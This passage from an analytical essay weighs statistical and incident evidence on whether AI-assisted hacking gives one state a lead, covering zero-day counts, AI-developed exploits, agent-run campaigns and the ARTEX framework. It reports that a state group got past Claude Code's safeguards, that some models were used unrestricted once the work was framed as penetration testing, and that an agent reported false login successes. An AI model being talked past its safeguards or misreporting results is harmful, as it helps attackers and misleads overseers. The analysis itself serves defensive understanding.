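Counts this small vary by chance even when use, detection and attribution all stay the same. To test the China-linked doubling, take the 15 zero-days from 2024 and 2025 together and suppose that each was equally likely to fall in either year, like the toss of a coin. The chance that ten or more of them fall in 2025 is

P = [C(15,10) + C(15,11) + … + C(15,15)] / 2¹⁵ = 4,944 / 32,768 ≈ 15%

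where C(15,10) is the number of ways to choose 10 items from 15. An unchanged rate would therefore produce a split at least this uneven, in this direction, about once in every seven pairs of years.

A likelihood ratio is more useful here than the 15%, which is not the probability that the rate stayed the same. That probability also depends on what an observer believed beforehand. A split of exactly 5 and 10 is about 2.3 times as likely if the underlying rate doubled as if it stayed the same. This is modest evidence of a doubling in detected and attributed use, and weaker evidence of a decisive gap, because better detection could also double the rate.

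The fall from 12 to 5 a year earlier was less likely to be luck. By the same test, an unchanged rate would produce a drop at least that large about 7% of the time. Google also attributed five zero-days to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025, a drop that an unchanged rate would produce only once in 32 tries. Even so, this is weak evidence that North Korea had lost its ability to find flaws, because comparing several countries over several years will turn up a few such swings by chance.

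The coin-toss model probably understates the chance of such a doubling. It treats every zero-day as an independent event, but one exploit chain can add three to the count at once, and one captured server can expose several. Such clusters make large swings more common.

On the same test, a rise from 10 attributed zero-days would fall below 1% only if the 2026 count reached about 25. The result is 0.8% for 25 and 1.2% for 24. An observer who uses this threshold will rarely raise a false alarm but will miss many real increases. If the true rate doubled from 10 to 20, with detection and attribution unchanged, the count would reach 25 only about 16% of the time. If the rate tripled to 30, it would do so about 84% of the time.

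Chinese groups probably did not greatly increase their use of zero-days in 2025, unless detection also fell. The China-linked count averaged nine a year over the three years. If use had tripled and investigators had detected and attributed the same share as before, the expected count would have been about 27, and a count as low as the 10 recorded in 2025 would have been extremely unlikely. A tripling remains possible if detection fell from 30% to 10%, because the expected count would then have stayed at nine.

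### What the 2026 figures add

Google Threat Intelligence Group updated its figures at the end of September in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers exploited an average of 11 zero-days a month from January to August, up from 8 a month in 2025. That is about 88 in eight months, nearly as many as in all of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be around 130, well above the old range.

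Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, calls the increase marginal. It is small compared with the rise in all exploited flaws, from 10.5 to 18 a month, but it is probably not due to chance. If the rate had stayed at its 2025 level, the chance of a rise this large would be roughly 1%, depending on how Google rounded its averages. Greig (2026), in *Google*, quotes Google researchers, who attribute the wider growth in exploitation to the fast use of high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

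These averages cover criminals, spyware vendors and every state, so the rise is as consistent with diffusion or better detection as with one state's lead. A breakdown by state would help, but it would have the same uncertainties as the 2025 breakdown.

The number of known flaws has grown much faster than the number of zero-day attacks. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025 in another tally. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. Anthropic, an AI company with a large programme for finding flaws, accounts for only 442 of the entries, so there must be many other researchers and companies doing the same kind of work.

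Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, a share that VulnCheck describes as stable. Even at a stable share, the number exploited rises as more flaws are published, since 1.4% of 48,000 is fewer than 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. Google puts the share for 2026 disclosures at only 0.23%, so the figure depends heavily on what an organisation looks for and accepts as exploitation. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not report exploited flaws as a share of published ones, on the grounds that the CVE programme has let more organisations issue entries, which raises the number of published flaws without making software any worse.

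An exploited flaw can also go unlisted because nobody is watching for attacks on it. In November 2026, VulnCheck put decoy copies of OpenEMR, a free medical-records system, online in seven countries. Over 23 days, it recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws (Baines, 2026, *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*). None of the eight appeared in the US government's official catalogue of exploited flaws, so an analyst who relied on it would have missed these attacks.

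Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that British officials saw the same surge in discoveries, but experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. The article covers the annual review that the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber agency, published in November. This seems to conflict with Google's figures, possibly because the two measure different things. Google counts distinct flaws, so one that a single attacker tried once counts as much as one used to breach ten thousand networks. The number of exploited flaws could therefore rise while the number of damaging incidents hardly changed. Exploitation may also lag behind discovery, and the agency's chief, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

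The same review notes that even state-linked hackers often broke in through flaws for which patches already existed. A state with a thousand zero-days has little reason to use one against a ministry that has not installed available patches. Its lead might therefore be visible only in attacks on the few targets that keep their systems up to date.

A flaw that researchers report privately remains exploitable until the software's maker issues a patch. If an attacker independently finds and uses it before then, it counts as a zero-day, even though the maker already knew about it. If AI finds flaws faster than makers can fix them, the backlog could raise the zero-day count for every competent attacker at once.

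So far attackers have used few of the flaws that AI has found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) cites a VulnCheck researcher's view in July that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. Yet the flaws can be serious. Half of those that Google identified as probably AI-found let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google's researchers think this is largely because defenders point their AI tools at the most sensitive software.

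### Who held the first AI-developed zero-days?

In May 2026 Google announced that it had found, for the first time, a zero-day exploit that it believed was developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) attributes it to criminals planning a mass attack. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication (the extra code a user enters after a password) in a popular open-source system administration tool, but only for an attacker who already had a valid username and password.

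Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped to find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit. Its evidence was the style of the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes like those written for students, and a made-up severity score. An attacker can remove such evidence by tidying the code, so the first case Google recognised may not have been the first. A careful intelligence service would be less likely than a criminal gang to leave these traces.

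The criminals may never have used the exploit successfully. Google's discovery may have stopped them, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in their setup of it probably interfered. In the same report, Google described Chinese and North Korean groups as very interested in using AI to find flaws. One North Korean group had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. This is evidence of effort, but it does not establish that either country had obtained zero-days this way.

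By November there was a case possibly linked to a state. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes a server that Amazon's investigators found running Cairn, an open-source system that coordinates AI agents to test a network's defences. The operator had given Cairn the addresses of universities in East Asia and told it to gain access. The agents chose their own steps, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Amazon* that they found and exploited a flaw in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images.

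Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) reports that the company had high confidence that the flaw was a zero-day but only moderate confidence that the operator was linked to China. The clues included prompts in Simplified Chinese and a clock set to Chinese time, which would fit a government hacker, a contractor or a private individual. Amazon learned of the operation because the operator had left the server open to anyone on the internet, and with a password in place, this zero-day might never have been counted.

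Neither case is good evidence that one state is ahead. Criminals held the exploit that Google found in May, and the agents that Amazon watched ran on a system that anyone can download. Those agents also failed at other tasks, spending 16 hours and 148 steps on one target without getting in, and more than six hours trying over 30,000 username and password combinations on another. The two cases do suggest that the ability to find zero-days with AI is spreading, because people without a state's secret tools could already obtain AI-found zero-days in 2026.

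### Which attacks would be more telling than a count?

It would be harder to explain as luck if a state used several unrelated zero-days at once, meaning flaws in different products that do not form a single chain. If a state's detected zero-day attacks start at random moments, ten times a year on average, the chance that four or more start in the same calendar week at some point in the year is about one in 400. The imaginary week of break-ins that was given a likelihood ratio of 10 in the earlier examples was an event of this kind.

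Attacks do not start at random, though. A government might empty a small reserve in a crisis, or use up exploits that it expects defenders' AI tools to find soon. In the second case, the burst would come from a state about to lose its stock. Investigators would also need to establish when the state first used each exploit. If they found four exploits on a seized server, the four might look like a burst even though the state had used them months apart.

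A count of zero-days leaves out how difficult the targets were. Many of the enterprise flaws in Google's 2025 review came from basic failures, such as not checking user input. A flaw of that kind in a neglected product is weak evidence of the attacker's ability. Separate exploits for several well-defended phones or browsers would be stronger evidence. But spyware vendors specialise in phones and browsers, so investigators would have to rule out a purchase, perhaps by comparing the code with what the vendors are known to sell. They would also have to judge difficulty by what other attackers could do at the time, because a target that was hard in 2024 may be easy for everyone two years later.

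By this standard, the two AI-developed zero-days were unimpressive. One needed a stolen password, and the other was in a specialised research tool at a university.

How sparingly a state uses its exploits may reveal more than how many it uses. A state with few exploits saves them for important targets and stops when discovery looks likely, while one that can replace them easily can use one on a minor official, lose it to a patch and return the next day through a different flaw. A useful measure is therefore the time a group takes, after losing one zero-day, to use another against the same target. If one group repeatedly returned within days while every other state's groups took months, diffusion would be a poor explanation, because it should have shortened the interval for all of them.

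Google's review contains a faint version of this sign. In the past, only the best-resourced groups had zero-days, and they did not share them. Charrier and colleagues now see otherwise separate Chinese espionage groups exploiting the same flaws around the time of disclosure. They infer that these groups may be developing and sharing exploits faster. Sharing an exploit makes it more likely to be discovered, so its owners may now be less concerned about losing it. But the sharing could also mean only that Chinese agencies have become better organised.

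All these refinements describe attacks that have already happened, so they would reveal a gap late, and only if the leading state chose to use its advantage. Annual counts come even later. Google published its 2025 review in March 2026, so a reader relying on it would have learned of a January 2025 attack 14 months afterward.

Theft of source code can come before a surge in zero-day attacks. In 2025, hackers whom Google links to China used malware called BRICKSTORM to break into technology companies and target intellectual property that may have included source code and internal development documents. Charrier and colleagues warn that the thieves could search such material for new flaws in the companies' products. A state with capable AI models could do this quickly and in private, while its rivals could examine only the finished product. A run of such thefts would be a leading indicator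 of zero-days. But spies also steal source code to copy products, and a theft does not show whether the thief can find flaws in the code.

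## Would many simultaneous hacking campaigns reveal a lead?

Even a state with many exploits needs people to use them. If AI agents (models that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) took over most of this work, a state could run far more operations at once than you would expect from the size of its staff. Outsiders might notice an unusual number of simultaneous campaigns.

### Why staff set the limit

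Hacking a foreign ministry can take skilled operators weeks because every network is different. They have to work out which machine holds the mail, which accounts can open it and which security products might detect them. A careless command can expose the whole operation. According to *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article based on a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a sustained campaign with strategic effects takes roughly tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least a million dollars. Its example is the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, in which Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and copied the security clearance files of millions of people.

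The limit is most obvious in war. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in Just Security, found that Russian cyber activity in Ukraine became much less sophisticated within weeks of the 2022 invasion. The operators had used up their initial technical resources and turned to cruder, more opportunistic methods.

AI agents can increase the number of intrusions a unit runs at once without adding operators. Suppose a unit has 40 operators who each work 40 hours a week, and every intrusion needs 80 hours of skilled work a week. The unit can run 40 × 40 / 80 = 20 intrusions at once. If agents do 80% of the work, each intrusion needs only 16 operator hours a week and the unit can run 100. At 90%, it can run 200. Because the step from 80% to 90% doubles the total, a state with slightly more reliable agents could run far more intrusions than another state with the same number of operators.

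Those totals are based on the assumption that operators' time is the only constraint. A campaign also needs rented servers, untraceable false identities, and people who know which of a ministry's files matter. Agents can also read stolen mail, but someone still has to decide how to act on it.

### Concurrency, targets per operator, depth and stealth

"Scale" can mean at least four things. Concurrency is the number of separate operations a state runs at once. Targets per operator is the number of organisations it pursues divided by the number of people doing the work. Depth of access is how much of a victim's systems the attackers control, from one employee's account to administrator privileges and a foothold that survives attempts to remove it. Stealth is the chance that an intrusion stays unnoticed for as long as the attackers need.

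The number of hacking operations a state has in progress can fall while the state becomes more capable. On average, that number equals the number of operations started each week multiplied by their length in weeks. A unit that starts two a week, each lasting ten weeks, has 20 in progress. If AI agents let it start 20 a week and finish each in a day, it has only about three in progress, although it completes ten times as many. An observer should therefore count how many operations a state completes in a year as well as how many are in progress at once.

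Running many operations also makes each one easier to discover if they share servers or tools, because investigators who find one can follow the traces to the others. If each operation has an independent 5% chance of discovery in a month, the chance that investigators find at least one is 23% for five operations and 92% for fifty. A state can prevent one discovery from exposing the rest by keeping all fifty separate, but then it needs fifty sets of servers, accounts and tools. Running fifty separate operations is therefore a greater achievement than running fifty linked ones, but the separate ones are also harder to count.

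### Hundreds of victims without AI

In July 2025 hackers began exploiting new flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on servers that organisations ran themselves. The Dutch firm Eye Security soon counted more than 400 compromised systems. The victims included the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed two Chinese state groups and a third group that it believed was based in China. Neither company described any role for AI agents.

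The attackers could reach so many organisations because one method worked on every vulnerable server. Breaking into the four-hundredth took little more skill than breaking into the first, and a script could do most of it. Reading the documents on all those servers, or moving on to better-protected machines, would have taken much more work.

Victim counts in the hundreds are poor evidence that a state has an AI advantage. It would be better evidence if the state had breached four hundred organisations by forty different routes and tailored its work to each network, because human teams would have found that much harder to manage.

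### What Anthropic disclosed in November 2025

The first well-documented state campaign run mainly by AI agents was smaller than the SharePoint attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had bypassed the safeguards on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it against roughly 30 organisations worldwide. Anthropic said the targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Just Security reports that the group automated 80 to 90% of the operation.

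Anthropic wrote that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, and that only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as secret. Errors like these limit how many campaigns can run at once, because a person has to check each reported success.

Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with high confidence, but outsiders can't work out the number of targets per operator. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* notes evidence that the group had given other actors access to the operation, so the number of people involved is uncertain. The automation was remarkable if three people handled the thirty targets, but a team of sixty might have managed that many without AI.

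The group also relied on an American company that could inspect its requests and banned its accounts after detecting the activity. A state with an equally good model of its own would have had little reason to take that risk, so the case is mild evidence that this group had no better model at home in 2025. Just Security suggests the campaign may also have been an experiment, with a state testing autonomous capabilities piece by piece.

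### Eight agents in Taiwan

By the following summer an attacker could do something similar with free software. Over about four days in early July 2026, someone ran up to eight agents at a time against Taiwanese government systems. The Israeli firm Dream found the operator's entire workspace, an archive of roughly 1,400 files. It published its research on 12 August, according to OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack*.

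SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* reports that the agents attacked in 12 waves, each agent with its own target or technique. They mapped 21 connected government systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* adds that the operation later reached Taiwan's nuclear safety agency, seven energy companies, government IT suppliers and a government email system. *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* (Paganini, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the agents switched tactics without instructions when they got stuck.

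The operator had built the system from two open-source projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck says that the agents "invented nothing new" and that every confirmed path into the targeted systems relied on familiar failures. A competent human team could have gained the same access, though probably more slowly.

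The attribution is weak. Dream named no group, and Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attack on 13 August without publicly blaming a state. Experts suspect an operator based in China. But TechRadar notes that the case involved traditional Chinese characters, which are common in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, while mainland China uses simplified ones. The culprit could be someone else, or a mainland operator could have chosen traditional characters to mislead.

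The eight simultaneous agents emphasised in news reports all belonged to one campaign against one government and its suppliers. They are evidence that a single operator can now do several things at once. To conclude that a state is running many campaigns at once, analysts would need to find many such campaigns and have good grounds for attributing each one to that state.

### Small actors working at state-like scale

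In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes four groups of hackers from the report. Anthropic says it disrupted all their operations.

| Who | Reach | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| An espionage actor aligned with Russia | More than 20 government and defence organisations in Ukraine and Europe | Mailboxes from makers of drone parts, and the development kit for a drone vision system |
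| Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | Software for network equipment | More than a dozen possible zero-days in one month |
| Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Cloud accounts of more than 40 companies | More than 2,100 access tokens in about 34 hours |
| A lone activist using stolen access to AI models | European political parties | Not specified |

These cases give a rough idea of how few people were involved, which state operations usually don't. The activist worked alone. The ShinyHunters affiliates collected tokens from more than one company an hour, and Anthropic wrote that agents did nearly all the work. The security company Trend Micro describes a hacker group that compromised six Mexican government bodies in nine days around New Year 2026 with help from an AI agent. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*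 (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google has also warned about poorly resourced attackers.

The Russian-aligned actor reached many targets, and its agents also monitored whether security products recognised its malicious software, then rebuilt the software to avoid detection. The actor also spent days working out the design of the stolen drone system, including details of an unannounced product. Anthropic matched its behaviour to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. If that match is right, Russia as well as China was using agents to combine wide reach with depth and some stealth by August 2026.

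Anthropic argues that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign that a state is behind a hacking campaign, because an activist, a loose group of criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. If investigators keep attributing sophisticated campaigns to states, as they have in the past, their count of state campaigns will rise as criminals improve, even if no state does anything new.

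Anthropic's report is also no basis for estimating how common such campaigns are, because the company chose its most notable cases and a state that runs its own model would not appear in it.

### ARTEX, a hacking tool that anyone could copy

The largest set of AI-assisted campaigns in 2026 involved one free program, ARTEX. It automates penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July. The Wall Street Journal later identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer.

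The user gives ARTEX a target and an objective. According to IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026), a planning agent then picks the next step, worker agents run ordinary hacking tools, and every result goes into a shared map of the target that guides later steps. In September, ARTEX won a contest held by the Chinese technology company Baidu.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert of 13 November, users connect it to outside models, which can be American ones such as Claude and GPT or Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Kimi. Analysts found Chinese models most often on the attackers' copies of ARTEX they examined. Attackers favoured DeepSeek's Flash models because they were capable and fairly cheap and showed no observable safeguards when the user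 described the work as penetration testing.

Criminals and spies adopted ARTEX within weeks. The FBI says malicious use began by August at the latest. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, and attacks on Japanese companies followed in October. On 8 October the developer denied any connection with the attacks and announced that ARTEX would become closed source.

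By then the code had more than 12,000 forks, or copies made by other GitHub users. YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026) reports that the security company ReversingLabs sorted samples of ARTEX into 11 families of modified versions, and that a paid edition was on sale. One tampered copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, had a hidden back door that let outsiders control the computer running it, so the computer's owner might not be responsible for an attack launched from it.

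The withdrawal did not stop ARTEX from spreading. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. Some panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers rather than attackers.

### What Microsoft found

The best-documented state use of ARTEX was by a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0940 and considers aligned with the Chinese state. The group had been stealing data since 2021, and from September 2026 it used ARTEX to break into organisations in government, defence, energy, finance and other fields. Microsoft found that most of the targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). In several cases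 the group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

In October the group went after the customers of ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. Using credentials stolen from ConnectWise's cloud backup service, the group could "reach more than 2,250 tenants at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute", according to Microsoft (quoted in Kapko, 2026, *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*). A tenant is one customer's account with a cloud service. The FBI wrote that the operation enabled access to all these tenants, but YAC News describes the figure as attempted sign-ins, which fits Microsoft's wording better. The number of tenants the group actually accessed is not public.

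The number of attempts can be very high without meaning much. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that Taiwan's National Security Bureau recorded an average of 2.63 million Chinese intrusion attempts a day on the island's critical infrastructure in 2025, or about 30 a second. Storm-0940's 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute come to about 48 a second, so one campaign at that pace exceeded the average rate recorded against a whole country's critical infrastructure. The two figures count different kinds of attempt, and neither measures how deep the attackers got.

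Microsoft tied the ConnectWise attacks to Storm-0940 because internet addresses that ConnectWise published matched addresses from Microsoft's own investigations. The match is useful evidence but not conclusive, since attackers can rent or share servers.

Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026), published on 25 November, names Storm-0940 and five other groups as users of ARTEX. Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon are Chinese state groups, like Storm-0940, while Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet are North Korean. The fifth, Storm-3358, is after money and began attacking financial organisations in October, according to Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026). CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes another espionage campaign that used ARTEX with DeepSeek and a second commercial model.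 Security companies each use their own names for hacking groups, so VAPOR PANDA may be one that Microsoft already lists.

### Breaches at the CIA and the FBI

On 4 December The New York Times reported that US officials believed China-linked hackers were most likely behind several recent breaches of government networks (summarised in Constantin 2026, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*). The hackers had used ARTEX to enter an intelligence system used by the CIA and other spy agencies. They also appeared likely to have hit the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police across the country consult. Officials thought AI had probably let the hackers break into several systems in quick succession.

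This is the most striking evidence of a Chinese advantage because of who the victims were, but it was unclear how significant the breaches were. In November, Nextgov/FCW had described the intelligence system as unclassified. Breaching an unclassified CIA system seriously embarrasses the United States and may yield valuable information, but it is very different from reading the agency's secret files.

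### Did ARTEX put China ahead?

China seems to adopt new tools quickly. Dakota Cary, a fellow at the Atlantic Council who studies Chinese hacking, told the Times that China's security services are "often some of the first hackers" to deploy a tool that offers a better way to hack. If adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it, this habit could give China an advantage each time a new tool appears.

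ARTEX gave that advantage only briefly, if at all. Attackers hit South Korean banks in late September, the same month Storm-0940's known intrusions began, and North Korean groups were using the tool by late November. Any other state could have downloaded it in August and connected it to any model it chose. The American public also learns far more about Chinese operations against Washington than about American operations against Beijing, so the American side of the comparison is largely missing.

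The methods were ordinary too. Constantin writes that ARTEX typically attacks its targets with many exploits for known, unpatched flaws. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft*, quotes the company as saying that ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques". The FBI adds that it is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals and old services. Organisations can close many of these openings by patching and better maintaining their systems, so an advantage that depends on them would shrink as defenders caught up, even if slowly.

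ARTEX is also noisy, and by default it does nothing to hide its activity. Greig reports that Microsoft advises looking for a wide variety of requests from one source in a short time. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, a US company that develops offensive cyber tools, says that users give up both stealth and depth for speed. But Amazon executives say in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* (DiMolfetta, 2026) that attackers can move quickly and blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces.

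How much the noise matters depends on what the attacker wants. A thief who needs three hours to copy a database only has to avoid a response for that long, and the FBI warns that an attack may be over before defenders can coordinate a response. Speed can replace stealth in that case. It can't for a state that wants to be able to stop a rival's trains in a future war, because the state's foothold has to survive for months or years. A decisive gap requires something closer to this lasting access.

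The breaches at the US agencies are therefore weak evidence that China has a decisive gap. If, for illustration, such breaches were 70% likely with a decisive gap and 50% likely if the same tools had merely spread to everyone, the likelihood ratio would be 1.4, which would raise a 5% probability of a gap to about 7%. The true ratio could be below 1, because a state with far better private tools would have little reason to use a noisy public one against the CIA, unless it wanted to be mistaken for an ordinary user.

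In a second notice on 5 December, which ThreatRoundup summarises, the FBI said that people still pick the targets and supervise the work. The supply of skilled staff is still a constraint, though a looser one than before, and a state with more good operators can get more out of the same agents.

### A pattern that diffusion would not produce

Whether one state is ahead depends on what everyone else can do at the time. In late 2026, an attacker with free software and a cheap model could try to break into thousands of organisations and get deep into some of them within hours, though the activity would be very conspicuous. A state that does the same, even on a larger scale, may only have spent more money.

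Better evidence would be one state running many deep, stealthy intrusions at once, on a scale no other group could match. Suppose investigators discovered that a state had held quiet, privileged access to fifty well-defended organisations for months, even though they used different software and the state had entered them by different routes from separate servers. Suppose also that every other state's groups, using the best public tools, had managed this at only three or four. The spread of AI capabilities could explain a general rise in attacks, but it would not easily explain such a difference.

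A well-staffed agency might come close to this pattern without AI. US agencies believe Salt Typhoon breached at least nine large telecommunications companies in 2024, before ARTEX existed. Investigators would therefore want to know whether the number of targets had grown much faster than the number of operators. Court cases, leaks and defectors sometimes reveal the size of a hacking unit. Activity around the clock suggests automation but isn't evidence of a lead, because any user of ARTEX can produce it.

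Seeing the pattern would be strong evidence of a gap, but not seeing it would be only weak evidence against one. Suppose the probability of a gap starts at 5%, and outsiders have a 20% chance of seeing the pattern if there is a gap, because stealth would usually hide it, and a 1% chance if there isn't. Seeing it would then raise the probability of a gap to about 51%, while not seeing it would lower the probability only to about 4%. A wave of noisy campaigns would hardly change the estimate, because diffusion would produce one too.

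How long a state's advantage in deep, quiet intrusions lasts would help show where it came from. At least six groups, including criminals and groups from two states, were using ARTEX within four months of its release. If the advantage came from a tool like ARTEX, other states should begin to catch up within months. If it lasted a year after similar tools became public, it more probably came from something exclusive, such as better private models, secret data or unusually skilled staff.

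This would be a late sign if the campaigns took a year to discover. Noisy campaigns come to light sooner. Dream published its findings about five weeks after the attack on Taiwan, and the FBI issued its first ARTEX alert about three months after the earliest known misuse. Quiet campaigns can run undetected for much longer, and each victim may believe it is the only one. Fifty ministries in different countries would have to compare their records to learn that the same effort had targeted them all.

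## Does faster exploitation of disclosed flaws show that one state is ahead?

Attackers who use a known flaw have to reach a target before it installs the patch. ARTEX's users mostly relied on victims who were slow to patch. A state that could turn any new patch into a working exploit within hours could also get into networks whose owners patch promptly. Security companies track time-to-exploit, the interval between a flaw's disclosure or patch and its first known exploitation, and some of their figures have fallen steeply.

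### One flaw, four answers

The calculation is a subtraction:

time-to-exploit = date of first known exploitation − date of disclosure or patch

The time from disclosure to exploitation is negative if exploitation comes first. Choosing the dates is difficult. Suppose spies first use a flaw on 1 March. The software's maker announces the flaw on 8 March and releases a patch on 10 March. The flaw gets its CVE entry on 12 March, and a researcher publishes exploit code for it on 15 March. On 20 March CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, adds it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

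Analysts measure time-to-exploit over several different intervals, sometimes under the same name. The time from patch to first attack is minus nine days, and from disclosure to first attack it is minus seven, where a negative number means the attack came first. The time from the CVE entry to published exploit code is three days, and from the CVE entry to the CISA listing it is eight.

*Zero Day Clock – All The Pieces Matter* (2026) is a critique of the scoreboard Zero Day Clock by someone who works on VulnDB, a commercial database of security flaws. According to the critique, the scoreboard has defined its measure in two ways, one ending with confirmed exploitation and the other with an available exploit. The critic also argues that inaccurate disclosure dates can make ordinary flaws look like zero-days. The scoreboard showed 320 zero-days for 2024, compared with 89 in VulnDB.

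Zero Day Clock's headline figure fell from 2.3 years to 1.6 days in eight years. The critic attributes much of this to sparse records, since few organisations tracked exploitation systematically in 2018. Any comparison by year of disclosure is also skewed because recent flaws have had less time to be attacked late. Suppose attackers exploit 100 of the flaws disclosed each year, 60 of them five days after disclosure and 40 of them 400 days after. In early January 2026, the mean time to exploitation is 163 days for flaws disclosed in 2023 but five days for those disclosed in 2025, because attackers have not yet exploited the other 40. The mean falls even though attackers' behaviour has not changed.

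The dates used to measure how fast flaws are exploited are often unreliable. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation and could date a patch for only 15.7% of them. For about two-thirds of the flaws, the earliest "exploitation" date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. More than a thousand of the dates fell on days when someone had listed or imported a backlog, so the attacks had begun earlier, often by years. In a first attempt, 40% of their exploitation dates were actually the dates when someone published exploit code.

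### From 63 days to minus seven

Mandiant, which belongs to Google, measures time to exploitation from the patch's release and includes zero-days. Its mean was 63 days for 2018–19, 44 for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 for 2021–22, according to Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*. The mean fell to five days for 2023, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) puts it at one day before the patch for 2024 and an estimated seven days before for 2025.

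A few old flaws can dominate the early figures. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) described 60 flaws that Mandiant studied from 2018 and 2019. Most were zero-days, but one flaw dated from 2010 and attackers were first seen exploiting it in 2019. If a patch had been available for nine years, that flaw alone would add about 55 days to the mean. The 63-day figure may therefore depend heavily on whether Mandiant included such cases.

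The 2021–22 figure is also sensitive to a few cases. Seven of the 246 flaws had no patch, so Mandiant capped their intervals at the end of the year. Without the cap, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32.

The fall from 44 to 32 days probably wasn't due to faster exploitation of patched flaws (n-days). Mandiant's researchers thought n-day exploitation might even have slowed slightly, and the share of zero-days was almost the same in both periods (61% and 62%). If both are right, the mean can only have fallen because the zero-day intervals became more negative.

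A more negative interval for a zero-day means more time passed between the first known attack and the patch. Attackers may have improved and found the flaw earlier, but the interval can also become more negative without any improvement on their part, if investigators trace the attacks further back or the software's maker takes longer to fix the flaw.

The mix had also changed by 2023, when 97 of 138 flaws (70%) were zero-days. Attackers seem to have become faster at exploiting the other 41. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* reports that they exploited 56% of these within a month of the patch and only two after more than six months. In earlier years, at least a quarter had taken that long. The magazine also suggests that better detection may have revealed zero-day attacks that investigators would previously have missed.

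Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, takes the latest mean to show that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That may be true of the flaws Mandiant tracks, but a negative mean doesn't establish it. Suppose attackers exploit 30% of flaws 60 days before the patch and 70% of them 15 days after it. The mean is

0.3 × (−60) + 0.7 × 15 = −7.5 days

although most exploitation follows the patch. The median is 15 days.

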